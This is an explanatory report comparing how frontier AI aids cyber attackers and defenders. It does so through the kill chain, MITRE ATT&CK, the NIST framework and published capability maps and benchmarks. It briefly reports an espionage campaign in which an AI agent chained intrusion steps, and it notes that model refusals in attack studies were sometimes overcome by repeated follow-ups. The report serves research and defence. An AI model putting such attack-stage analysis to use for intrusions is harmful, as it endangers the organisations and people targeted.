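# Where frontier AI helps cyber attackers more than defenders: mapping the gaps with established security frameworks

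## What do the established frameworks describe?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents that developers build on them. These systems can write software, search it for flaws and operate other computers, which makes them useful to both cyber attackers and defenders. Researchers, AI companies and governments therefore want to know at which points of an attack frontier AI helps the attacker more, and at which points it helps the defender more. To find those points, they mostly use frameworks that security professionals were already using. These include the cyber kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK, which describe attacks, and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which describes defence.

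All three assume some basic vocabulary. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a fix that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no patch yet available. An N-day is a vulnerability that is publicly known but not yet fixed everywhere, because a patch protects a machine only once somebody installs it. Many intrusions need no vulnerability in this sense, since a working password is enough.

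### The cyber kill chain

The US defence company Lockheed Martin introduced the kill chain in a paper by three of its staff, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. Their concern was the "advanced persistent threat", a well-funded group that returns to the same targets for years to steal economic or military information. Antivirus software and routine patching had reduced the danger from self-spreading code, they argued, but did much less against people who adjusted each attempt by hand. They took the phrase "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, which uses it for the steps from finding a target to assessing a strike. It is a chain because a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process. Their version for computer intrusions has seven stages:

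1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packages an exploit with a remote-access program, often inside an ordinary-looking document.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets the package to the target, typically through an email attachment, a website or a USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, because of a software flaw or because a user was fooled into starting it.
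5. Installation: the attacker plants a backdoor on the machine in order to keep access to it.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, which gives the attacker hands-on control.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, usually copying data out, sometimes altering or destroying it.

Hutchins and colleagues meant this as a planning tool for defenders. They listed defences for each stage in a table, grouped by six kinds of action (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy). At the exploitation stage, for example, monitoring software on the machine can detect an exploit, a patch denies it, and memory protection can disrupt it once it has started. At the delivery stage, an alert employee counts as a means of detection.

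The grid is useful because an attacker has to get through every stage, so one working defence anywhere stops the attempt. The paper illustrates this with a campaign of three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders detect the packaged file and block its delivery, and in doing so discover a zero-day exploit they had no defence against. In March the attackers get past the earlier detections by using the same exploit with new packaging and a new delivery route, but a defence at another stage stops them. By June the defenders have detections and defences layered from weaponization to command and control. The zero-day was the technically impressive part of the operation, but it gained the attackers little because they reused so much else.

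Hutchins and colleagues conclude from this that persistent attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders, a view they present as contrary to conventional wisdom. Their conclusion depends on attackers having to reuse tools and infrastructure, because building everything afresh for each attempt would cost too much. This reuse gives defenders something to recognise. If AI made new tools cheap enough, attackers would have less need to reuse old ones, but they would still have to pass every stage.

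The kill chain describes an attack in much more detail before entry than after it. The first six stages cover gaining entry and control, and the seventh covers everything the attacker does next, including lateral movement from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Lateral movement can be long, difficult and hard to detect. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes that intruders who use legitimate credentials and the network's own tools may be stealthier than those who install their own. *Understanding the Stages of the Cyber Kill Chain*, from the University of Tulsa, notes that the model's emphasis on the perimeter is also dated, because many organisations no longer have a single perimeter to defend.

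### MITRE ATT&CK

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, began ATT&CK in 2013 to catalogue what intruders do once they are inside a Windows network. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics, according to the framework's design document, *MITRE ATT&CK®* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018). ATT&CK now also covers other operating systems, cloud services, phones and industrial equipment, as well as what attackers do before they get in.

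In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, and a technique is a particular way of reaching it. Stealing passwords, for example, is a tactic with several techniques, many of which divide into sub-techniques. Strom and colleagues treat tactics as tags because one technique can serve more than one goal. In their example, an intruder may use a scheduled task to keep a foothold or to gain higher permissions. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, ATT&CK's tactics are unordered, unlike the kill chain's phases, and some may never occur in a given intrusion, because an attacker's goals change along the way.

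The current version, number 20, dates from 13 October 2026. For company networks and cloud systems it contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, as the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records. MITRE defines each tactic by what the attacker is trying to do:

- Before entry, reconnaissance gathers information for planning, and resource development obtains what the operation needs.
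- Initial access gets the attacker into the network, and execution runs malicious code there.
- Persistence maintains the foothold, and privilege escalation gains higher permissions.
- Stealth makes the activity look normal, while defense impairment breaks the security tools, so that defenders cannot see what is happening or cannot trust what they see.
- Credential access steals account names and passwords, discovery works out what the network contains, and lateral movement crosses it.
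- Collection gathers the data of interest, command and control keeps up communication with compromised machines, exfiltration takes data out, and impact manipulates, interrupts or destroys systems and data.

Studies from 2025 and early 2026 used version 18 (October 2025) or earlier, so they count 14 tactics, one fewer than the current version. In April 2026, MITRE split "defense evasion" into stealth and defense impairment, as the April edition of its *Updates* (2026) explains. A figure for defense evasion in an older study therefore covers both current tactics, and dividing it between them requires going back to the underlying techniques.

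MITRE compiles the catalogue mainly from public reports of incidents, with some published research on new techniques, so it probably omits behaviour that nobody has noticed or reported. Version 20 adds AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. But the catalogue lists actions separately, so a count of techniques can still miss what is new about an attack. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025 stood out for its use of an AI agent to chain the steps together, not for the number of techniques.

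ATT&CK is also a poor checklist. Strom and colleagues call coverage of every technique unrealistic, and some techniques should not set off an alarm. For example, ATT&CK lists logging in with a valid account because intruders do it, but employees also do it all day, and only the context distinguishes an intruder's login from an employee's.

### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework and D3FEND

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, or CSF, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and takes the organisation as its unit. In version 2.0, NIST (2024) sorts the results an organisation should aim for into six functions:

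- Govern: leaders set strategy, policy and responsibilities for cyber risk, including the risk that comes from suppliers.
- Identify: the organisation knows what hardware, software and data it has, and what threatens them.
- Protect: safeguards such as access control, staff training and backups make attacks less likely or less harmful.
- Detect: people and tools watch for signs of an attack and analyse them.
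- Respond: staff contain an incident, investigate it and report it.
- Recover: staff restore the affected systems and operations.

The CSF divides its functions into 22 categories, and the categories into specific outcomes. It does not prescribe how to achieve these outcomes. For example, it lists tested backups as an outcome but leaves each organisation to decide how to make and test them. An organisation can write a profile of the outcomes it achieves now and the ones it wants, and can limit the profile to one threat, such as ransomware.

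NIST says organisations should address all six functions concurrently, although the last few do follow one another within an incident. Work under govern, identify, protect and detect goes on continuously, while the capacity to respond and recover has to be ready at all times.

The CSF lacks engineering detail. Kaloroumakis and Smith, in *Toward a Knowledge Graph of Cybersecurity Countermeasures*, describe it as concerned with activity and organisation, and they found that existing knowledge bases in general did not explain precisely enough how a countermeasure works. In response, they developed D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques meant as a counterpart to ATT&CK, at MITRE with funding from the US National Security Agency. MITRE released a first version in June 2021 and version 1.0 in January 2025, as SecurityInfoWatch reported in *MITRE launches D3FEND 1.0, a milestone in cybersecurity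 ontology* (2025).

D3FEND links attacks to defences through digital artifacts, its term for components of a computer system such as files, user accounts and streams of network traffic. If an attack technique acts on an artifact that a countermeasure protects or analyses, a query can infer that the countermeasure is relevant to the technique. Kaloroumakis and Smith drew heavily on more than 500 patents and deliberately included approaches that nobody had yet put into practice, so a link does not show that a countermeasure works well or that anyone uses it.

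### One ransomware intrusion, three descriptions

A hypothetical but ordinary ransomware attack shows how the frameworks fit together. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. In this case, an employee of a mid-sized company uses the same password at work and on a shopping site, and thieves steal the shopping site's customer records. An intruder buys the password. The company's remote-access service requires no further proof of identity, so the intruder logs in as the employee, installs a remote-control program and explores the network. Over the following days, the intruder obtains an administrator's credentials, reaches the file servers, copies out customer data and encrypts the files on the servers.

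| Event | Kill-chain stage | ATT&CK tactic | CSF function that should stop or limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder buys a stolen password | Reconnaissance, loosely | Resource development | Identify (threat intelligence) |
| Intruder logs in as the employee | No clean match; nearest is exploitation | Initial access | Protect (authentication) |
| Intruder installs a remote-control program | Installation | Persistence | Protect (blocking unauthorised software) |
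| The program contacts the intruder's server | Command and control | Command and control | Detect (network monitoring) |
| Intruder explores the network | Actions on objectives | Discovery | Detect (monitoring of account activity) |
| Intruder takes an administrator's credentials and reaches the file servers | Actions on objectives | Credential access, then lateral movement | Protect (limited permissions); respond (containment) |
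| Intruder copies customer data out | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration | Detect (network monitoring); respond (containment) |
| Intruder encrypts the files | Actions on objectives | Impact | Protect (backups); recover (restoration) |

An analyst could defend a different entry in several cells, but no choice of entries would make the columns match. Of the two attack frameworks, the kill chain puts the last four events in one stage, while ATT&CK spreads them over five tactics. Weaponization and delivery, which are earlier kill-chain stages, have no event of their own because nobody built or sent a weapon. Hutchins and colleagues allow that exploitation can target users instead of software, but buying a password from a third party barely fits even that description. A study that sorts AI's effects by kill-chain stage will therefore group together much of what happens in a case like this one,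 which a study that sorts by tactic will separate.

Attack and defence match even less closely. Protect appears in four rows, from the login to the encryption, and three events each involve two functions. Govern appears in no row, although a policy requiring a second login factor for remote access is a governance decision and could have ended this intrusion at the second row. The timing also differs, because the company's recovery from the last event depends on backups made and tested months before the first.

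The frameworks classify different things. The kill chain and ATT&CK classify what an attacker does during an intrusion, the kill chain in a fixed order and ATT&CK without one. The CSF classifies an organisation's standing work, most of which goes on whether or not anyone is attacking. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction between "threat-based" and "functional" approaches and argues that they complement each other. Functional approaches give broad protection against known and unknown threats, but make it difficult to judge which threats are covered. Threat-based ones help defenders prepare for particular methods of attack, but cover only adversaries. D3FEND partly connects the two kinds of framework at the level of individual techniques. In the ransomware case, the employee's account is an artifact that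 the intruder's login uses and that a second login factor protects. However, D3FEND does not match the CSF's six functions to the kill chain's seven stages, and researchers who want to map AI's effects on both attack and defence have had to build further maps on top of these frameworks.

### Uplift and the capability gap

Uplift is what an actor can do with AI beyond what the same actor could do without it. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes two forms. Capability uplift improves skills, so that more people can carry out sophisticated attacks. For example, a novice who could never have got past the employee's laptop might now reach the file servers. Throughput uplift increases scale and speed. A practised gang might run the same intrusion against forty companies in the time it used to need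 for four, although no single victim would see anything new. Defenders can also gain both forms of uplift.

A capability gap is a difference between how much AI helps attackers and how much it helps defenders at a given stage or in a given function. Older security writing, such as that of Hutchins and colleagues, uses the phrase to mean a hole in one organisation's own defences. Saying that a gap exists is a stronger claim than saying "AI can do X", and harder to establish, because it compares how much AI helps each side.

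In an invented example, an N-day flaw becomes public on the same day as its patch. Without AI, attackers need 10 days to produce a working exploit and a company needs 14 days to install the patch, so the company is exposed for 4 days. Suppose AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day. If it also cuts the company's time to 7 days, the exposure grows to 6 days, because the attackers have gained more time than the company. If it cuts the company's time to 3 days instead, the exposure shrinks to 2 days, because the company has gained more. The headline "AI writes an exploit in a day" is true in both cases, so the company can't tell from it whether its exposure has grown or shrunk.

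This example is unusually simple because both sides' gains are measured in time. In other cases, the units differ. An attacker's gain at lateral movement might be measured in hours saved, and a defender's gain at detection in the additional share of intrusions caught, so subtracting one from the other can't give a single figure for the gap.

Even the attacker's side of the comparison needs a baseline, because uplift depends on what the attacker could already do by other means, and test results usually show only what the model can do. In the 2011 paper, for example, weaponization is typically done with an automated tool, so a model that can do it may add little for an attacker who has such a tool, and a good deal for one who does not. Defenders may also use the same ability for the same purpose. Strom and colleagues define the "tools" in ATT&CK as software that a defender, a professional tester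 or an attacker could use, and a model that can find flaws can likewise find them for any of these users.

Finally, the ability may matter little to the attacks that actually happen. Rodriguez and colleagues make a related complaint about current testing. Defenders cannot tell from a high score on a reverse-engineering exercise what to buy or which procedures to change, because the score does not show how AI would alter the cost of a real attack. The ransomware intruder above exploited no software flaw, so an AI model that wrote flawless exploits would not have changed that intrusion. A model could have changed it by finding reused passwords more easily or by helping the company notice an odd login.

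## How are attack and defence put on the same map?

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to put attack and defence on one map. The team, from Google and two University of California campuses, sorted attacks on computer systems into seven steps and defences into five. For each step, they used the published literature to assess how far AI use had progressed, and identified which benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) measure what AI can do. They also surveyed experts and gave reasons why attackers might gain more, but the map is based on the literature and the benchmarks.

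### Twelve steps and four grades

The attack steps keep the names and order of the kill chain, from reconnaissance to actions on objectives. Within these steps, Potter and colleagues place activities that ATT&CK treats as separate tactics. For example, they put privilege escalation and credential access under command and control. In the ransomware example, the theft of an administrator's credentials fell under actions on objectives, so two analysts using the same seven steps can still classify the same event differently. Attacks that work by deceiving people have their own part of the map.

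The defence steps do not come from the CSF. They are:

1. Proactive testing: defenders look for weaknesses before an attacker does, either by staging an authorised attack (penetration testing) or by searching software for flaws.
2. Attack detection: defenders recognise malicious software or an intrusion.
3. Triage and forensics: analysts work out what a flaw or incident is, how serious it is and what caused it.
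4. Remediation development: somebody writes a fix.
5. Remediation deployment: somebody installs the fix on the affected systems.

To fill in the map, the team searched Google Scholar for work published between 2021 and August 2025. They accepted company reports, technical blogs and social media posts as well as academic papers. The search produced more than 500 items, which five researchers cut to 183, giving priority to conference papers, preprints from leading AI labs and large companies, and highly cited work. They then gave each step one of four grades:

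- No demonstrated effect: they found no AI-related impact on the step.
- Demonstration in research papers: they found research but no real-world reports.
- Demonstration in real-world attacks: they found research and a few early real-world cases. Despite its name, this grade applies to defence too.
- Large-scale real-world deployment: AI is in wide use, or has had a noticeable real-world impact.

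The "or" in the top grade joins two different criteria. A security product that thousands of companies have installed would qualify even if it stopped very little, and an attack method behind a few expensive frauds might qualify even if hardly any criminals used it.

The team also applied its search limits loosely. Potter and colleagues define frontier AI as foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) and agents built on them. Yet the works they list under command and control include *DeepDGA*, a 2016 paper by Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar on generating internet domain names automatically. It was published five years before the search period begins and well before the models in question. Some of the work listed in that row therefore involves older kinds of AI.

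### The results up to August 2025

The table below combines the literature review with the benchmark counts. Potter and colleagues merged some attack steps when counting benchmarks, so a few rows share a count.

| Step | AI use in the literature | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1: reconnaissance | Real-world use for scanning and for gathering information about victims | 1 |
| Attack 2: weaponization | Research on malware and exploits; real-world use mostly in simpler attacks, such as flooding a website with traffic | 2 for malware creation, 7 for exploiting vulnerabilities |
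| Attack 3: delivery | Real-world help with guessing passwords and getting past second login factors | 2 |
| Attack 4: exploitation | Research only: simple exploits, but no chains of exploits | 3, shared with installation |
| Attack 5: installation | Real-world use for installing malware, none for persistence | 3, shared with exploitation; 0 for persistence and evasion |
| Attack 6: command and control | Research on privilege escalation and domain names; real-world use for credential access | 1, shared with actions on objectives |
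| Attack 7: actions on objectives | Growing real-world use against web, mobile and cloud systems, with significant losses | 1, shared with command and control |
| Defence 1: proactive testing | Research and some real-world demonstrations, without evidence of wide adoption | 1 for penetration testing, 12 for vulnerability detection |
| Defence 2: attack detection | Real-world use in detecting malware and intrusions | 4 |
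| Defence 3: triage and forensics | Early-stage use, mostly research | 2 |
| Defence 4: remediation development | Research on writing patches, and a few real fixes | 5 |
| Defence 5: remediation deployment | Nothing | 0 |

From this, Potter and colleagues conclude that frontier AI affects attack much more than defence. They say it has "no measurable impact" on remediation and deployment.

Much of the contrast between attack and defence comes from attacks on people, where Potter and colleagues find large-scale effects. The contrast is much weaker between attacks on systems and defences of systems. They write that AI's influence on most attack steps remained at the research stage, but their own summaries mention some real-world use in six of the seven steps. The first statement probably refers to the finer activities within each step. There is some real-world use in three or four of the five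 defence steps, depending on how one treats the patches.

The evidence behind individual rows is also thin for both attack and defence. The only real-world citation for reconnaissance is a report on state-linked hacking groups. It describes one group, Forest Blizzard, using a language model to learn about satellite capabilities, and another, Salmon Typhoon, using one to gather information. Potter and colleagues cite the same report under weaponization and delivery, so three of the seven attack rows draw on it. For defence, attack detection seems to rest on Microsoft's Project Ire, a system that identifies malware autonomously. Triage seems to rest on CrowdStrike's own product page for its AI assistant, which is weak evidence that the assistant helps.

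Some parts of the map have become outdated since August 2025, including exploitation and the steps that follow it. Potter and colleagues had found a good deal of research there but few real cases. Since then, the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and reported that November used an AI agent to chain together the steps of an intrusion, and MITRE has added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to ATT&CK. Their statement that AI cannot craft exploit chains describes the models of mid-2025 and can't be used to judge those of late 2026. It was doubtful even at the time, because two rows further down they say that research has generated such chains for privilege escalation, and they cite the same paper in both places.

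The search for software flaws has changed too. By the end of November 2025, *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (Song, 2025), by one of the paper's co-authors, described frontier models that discover zero-days for "a few dollars". This affects both weaponization and proactive testing, since attackers and defenders are looking for the same flaws. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in June, on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that frontier capabilities were advancing rapidly. That is a reason to distrust old entries in general, but it is too broad to justify changing any particular one.

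### Missing capability and missing evidence

An empty or weak entry on the map can mean that AI is bad at something, or that nobody has checked. The number of benchmarks helps distinguish the two.

Potter and colleagues found 34 cybersecurity benchmarks. They started with several well-known ones chosen from their own knowledge of the field, then added others that those works cite. They did not count benchmarks made up only of questions about security, since answering a question about an attack is different from carrying one out. The rows add up to 40 because some benchmarks appear more than once. AutoPenBench, for example, is counted under reconnaissance and initial access for attackers and under penetration testing for defenders.

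Defence has more entries than attack, 24 against 16, so the lack of evidence for defence is not simply due to researchers testing only offence. But half of the defence entries are for one activity, vulnerability detection. Counting the entries for exploiting vulnerabilities, triage and writing patches as well, 26 of the 40 entries concern software flaws. Everything an attacker does from delivery onwards has six entries, three of them from one benchmark, SecCodePLT. It is also the only benchmark for command and control and actions on objectives, so any fault in its design would affect all the evidence about these last two stages of an attack.

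A zero in this count means that the team found no benchmark. Their method would tend to miss the newest ones, because a benchmark can't cite later work. Even so, the zeros for persistence and evasion and for remediation deployment are informative, because they mean the team had no test results to show whether AI was good or bad at these tasks.

Even where tests exist, a low score can have several explanations. SecCodePLT includes a network in which a model has to carry out an attack on a set target from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-4o tried and seldom succeeded, which is fair evidence that it lacks the capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the requests, so its result is evidence about its safeguards and a poor guide to what it could do for someone who got around them. In reconnaissance, simple agents found potential victims on a remote network but could not identify which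 of a particular target's services were vulnerable. Potter and colleagues attribute this to the limited information that standard scanning tools return and to the agents' shallow interaction with the target, so better tools might have changed the result even with the same model.

Claims about what AI cannot do can quickly go out of date. In an earlier version of their paper, Potter and colleagues concluded from the benchmarks that AI cannot generate valid malware. In the third version, they cite research papers as showing that language models can generate working malware that often evades detection. The earlier conclusion rested on only two benchmarks of malware creation, whose measures of success Potter and colleagues themselves call limited.

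A well-filled row can still be poorly measured. Most vulnerability-detection benchmarks with labelled code show the model a single function. Many of the labels are unreliable because a function may be dangerous only because of something elsewhere in the program. The attack-detection benchmarks include Drebin, a collection of Android malware from 2014. AI models score very highly on datasets of this kind, but the datasets contain duplicates and shortcuts that can let a model score well without learning to recognise attacks. For remediation development, the most popular benchmark is SWE-bench, a set of problems reported in open-source Python projects. As the earlier version of the paper points out, most of these are ordinary bugs unrelated to security.

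Remediation deployment is blank in both the literature and the benchmarks. Hospitals take an average of 471 days to deploy fixes, according to Song, so the step clearly needs help. Potter and colleagues suggest that AI could write test cases, resolve conflicts and analyse which programs depend on which, among other jobs. These are fairly ordinary software tasks, so the gap is weak evidence that AI can't do them. But some of the 471 days may go on other things, such as waiting for a time when a hospital can safely switch a system off. A benchmark for the software tasks alone would then overstate how much AI could shorten the delay.

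### What the grades leave out

The four grades record how far people have used AI at a step but don't measure how much it helped. Forest Blizzard's questions to a language model about satellites count as real-world use, though the group might have learned the same things from a search engine. An AI system that halved the cost of a difficult exploit, but only in a laboratory, would get a lower grade. The grades are also ranks with no fixed distance between them, so subtracting a defence step's grade from an attack step's grade doesn't measure a capability gap.

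Potter and colleagues start from "marginal risk", which they define as the threats that AI introduces or amplifies beyond traditional methods of attack. This is close to uplift. But they define it only for attacks, and a step can get any of the four grades even if nobody has measured what people could do there without AI.

Measuring the benefit requires experiments with people, such as RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. That study's results may point to a larger uplift for novices. It also found that refusals slowed some participants down, which evidence of use would miss. Half of those with AI access had the model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of that half had to follow up three or more times. RAND recommends focusing such measurements on bottlenecks, the stages whose cost or difficulty limits how many attacks succeed, because a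 small uplift there could soon lead to more successful attacks. The four-grade scale gives bottlenecks no extra weight.

The literature also covers the two sides differently. A successful attack has a victim and often leads to an investigation or sometimes a news story, whereas a prevented attack usually leaves nothing to publish, and the defender may never learn whether it would have succeeded otherwise. Defensive use inside companies is also hard to observe. In the earlier version of their paper, the team note that industry uses language models for penetration testing but that they lack statistics on how widely. These gaps make defence look weaker than it is, but there is also a bias in the other direction. Victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote the email or malware used against them, while security companies have good reason to advertise the AI in their products. It is unclear which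 effect is larger.

On the attack side, Potter and colleagues found more AI impact on attackers' final goals than on particular stages of an attack. They explain that most reports disclose only the final impact, and they counted a report towards a stage only if it clearly specified what happened there. The map may therefore show little AI impact in the middle stages partly because of how companies write up incidents.

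The choice of defence steps matters at least as much. Apart from attack detection, the five steps cover only the handling of a software flaw, from its discovery to the installed patch. The map has no row for identity management, backups or recovery. It therefore leaves out the defences that could have stopped or limited the attack in the ransomware example, such as a second login factor or tested backups, because that attack involved no software flaw. If AI helped a company find accounts with too many permissions, or restore its servers in a day instead of a week, the map would show no gain for defence.

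### Regrading remediation development

The grade for a single step can depend on rules that look like technicalities. For example, Potter and colleagues describe remediation development in two ways. Early in the paper, they report that AI agents from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, discovered and patched zero-days. Shortly afterwards, they conclude that remediation shows no measurable impact. In the earlier version, remediation development and deployment shared one row with the grade "no demonstrated effect", although the same row included research on generating patches and a real fix for a bug in SQLite, a widely used database program.

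| Rule | Evidence that counts | Grade for remediation development |
|---|---|---|
| Grade development and deployment together, by the weaker of the two | No work on deployment | No demonstrated effect |
| Grade development alone, and leave out competitions and isolated fixes | Research on generating patches | Demonstration in research papers |
| Grade development alone, and apply the definitions as written | The same research, plus the competition's patches and the SQLite fix | Real-world demonstration |

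Grading the two together makes sense for judging whether users are safer, because a patch protects no one until it is installed. Leaving out competitions makes sense for judging what defenders do in ordinary work. But the definitions as written require only research and a few early real-world cases, and remediation development has both.

The choice also changes which side looks further ahead, even though the facts are the same. On the attack side, the evidence for exploitation comes only from research. Under the joint rule, exploitation ranks above remediation development, so AI seems to do more for people who exploit flaws than for people who fix them. Under the definitions as written, the order is reversed.

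A similar choice affects the attack rows. Potter and colleagues cite their source for the competition's zero-days again under weaponization, where they list SQLite bugs among the flaws that "real-world attacks" have begun to use language models to find. The system that found these bugs came out of a competition to build defensive tools. If the bugs count as attack evidence because an attacker might have made the same discovery, then flaws that attackers find should also count as evidence for defenders' proactive testing, and the two rows would become hard to tell apart. Moving the SQLite case to the defence side would not change the grade for weaponization, which has other real-world citations, but it would remove one of only two examples of attackers using AI to find flaws.

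Careful readers can draw different conclusions from such a map. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) cites Potter and colleagues when it says that AI may let defenders work faster, at larger scale and more consistently than people can alone. Their paper supports this as a claim about what AI could do, but its grades measure what people had already done with AI, and by that measure defence was behind attack.

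### The NIST profile

The US government has a map of its own, which starts from the defender's work. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, apply the CSF to AI. Staff of NIST and MITRE wrote the document, also known as NIST IR 8596, as a "community profile", which sets out which CSF outcomes deserve priority in a particular context. It has three focus areas:

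- Secure: protecting the AI systems that an organisation itself uses.
- Defend: using AI to improve cyber defence, and understanding the difficulties of doing so.
- Thwart: building resilience against attacks that use AI.

NIST draws Secure, Defend and Thwart as three overlapping circles. Defend and Thwart are the relevant areas for comparing attack and defence, because Secure covers AI as a target rather than as a tool for attackers or defenders.

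The profile has one table for each of the six CSF functions, with priorities and considerations for the three focus areas side by side. The govern table takes up about 20 pages and the recover table, the shortest, about six. Because the profile includes recovery, backups and access control, it covers much of the defensive work that the five steps of Potter and colleagues leave out.

The current version is still the preliminary draft of 16 December 2025. NIST took comments on it until the end of January 2026 and held a workshop that month. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's stability over time and the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the workshop's themes. Three online working sessions followed in April and May. In November 2026, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as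 "Reviewing Comments", and the next stage, an initial public draft, had not appeared. The draft keeps the old name, but the page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", after a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

The profile can show which parts of an organisation's work AI affects, and whether as a tool, a threat or both. This helps locate possible capability gaps, particularly in functions that researchers have neglected, but it can't confirm them, because a priority is only advice about where to spend effort. An outcome may deserve high priority because AI has made attacks worse, because AI offers defenders an easy improvement, or because it was always important. Unlike Potter and colleagues, NIST doesn't grade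 the evidence for AI's effects in the draft, and it was still asking reviewers how AI should affect the priority of each outcome.

The thwart area sorts what defenders should do about AI-enabled attacks into the same six functions as the rest of the profile. It doesn't describe the attacks stage by stage. If AI made lateral movement much easier, the consequences would be spread across protect, detect and respond, and a reader would have to piece the cause together from several tables.

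Suppose the final version gave high priority under Recover both to restoring systems with AI and to preparing for AI-enabled attacks on backups. A hospital could plan for both, but its next recovery could still be faster or slower than the last, depending on how many hours AI saved its staff and how many it added, which someone would have to measure.

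## Which stages of an attack does AI make cheaper?

Potter and colleagues graded each stage by how far people had used AI there. This doesn't distinguish the stages well, since the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic studied used AI for all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK. Comparing the time, money and skill each stage takes may work better, because attackers have limited amounts of all three and spend far more of them on some stages than on others. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main cyber risk from frontier AI is a collapse in the time, money and skill needed for stages that used to be slow, expensive or difficult.

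### A price index for attacks

Their method borrows from the measurement of inflation, where statisticians follow the price of a fixed basket of goods. It has four stages:

1. Choose a "basket" of typical attacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each attack, using incident data and expert estimates.
3. Test an AI model on tasks that resemble those bottlenecks.
4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score", which is higher the more the model could lower attackers' costs.

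The basket holds seven kinds of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service with traffic), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting other people's communications), SQL injection (reaching a website's database through its input fields), zero-day attacks, and cross-site scripting (planting code in web pages that other people visit). To choose them, the team analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of real breaches, and favoured attacks that are common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion suits a search for danger, but it means a fall in the cost of this basket would overstate how much AI has reduced the cost of attacks in general. The seven kinds also overlap, since an intruder can get in by phishing and then install ransomware, which is a type of malware.

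To identify the bottlenecks, the team combined Mandiant's records of how past breaches unfolded with a survey of ten offensive-security experts at Google. Each expert took two famous attacks from a list of thirteen, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They estimated what each kill-chain stage would cost if a Google security expert of median skill repeated the attack without AI. The team priced labour at a salary of $500,000, added direct expenses, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

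| Kill-chain stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

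The $525,000 comes almost entirely from SolarWinds, an espionage operation in which intruders hid a backdoor in a software company's updates. Without that case, the average for actions on objectives falls to $16,500 and the share to 11 per cent. Weaponization's lead is more reliable because it was a bottleneck in nine attacks.

These figures are estimates by employees of one company, and for six of the thirteen attacks only one expert made the initial estimate. The team chose attacks with exceptional impact, so the shares apply better to elaborate operations than to everyday crime. Among the thirteen, bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the stages in the big data breaches than in the other attacks. The intruder in the earlier ransomware example bought a password and skipped weaponization.

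### How the Gemini models did

In early 2025 the team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, then a recent Google model, on 50 tasks from the company Pattern Labs. The tasks were private, so the model could not have seen them in training. In each, it had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, using at most 30 commands. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial tasks, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones.

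Rodriguez and colleagues also give success rates by skill, but not the number of tasks behind each rate. If every task belongs to exactly one skill, only one set of numbers fits both the percentages and the total:

| Skill | Success rate | Tasks solved, if none counts twice |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (staying hidden) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11% | 1 of 9 |
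| Vulnerability exploitation | 6% | 1 of 16 |

Some tasks may have tested several skills, in which case the real numbers would differ. The groups are small either way, and on these numbers one more success would have doubled the rate for reconnaissance. Rodriguez and colleagues list reconnaissance among the neglected areas where AI shows "significant potential", which is hard to reconcile with a score of about one in nine.

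Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at operational security because those tasks needed fewer long sequences of exactly correct commands, so the 40 per cent may partly reflect the form of the tasks. Still, the tasks tested something that most evaluations leave out. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) write in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that existing tests often overlook evasion and persistence, and Potter and colleagues later found no benchmark for either.

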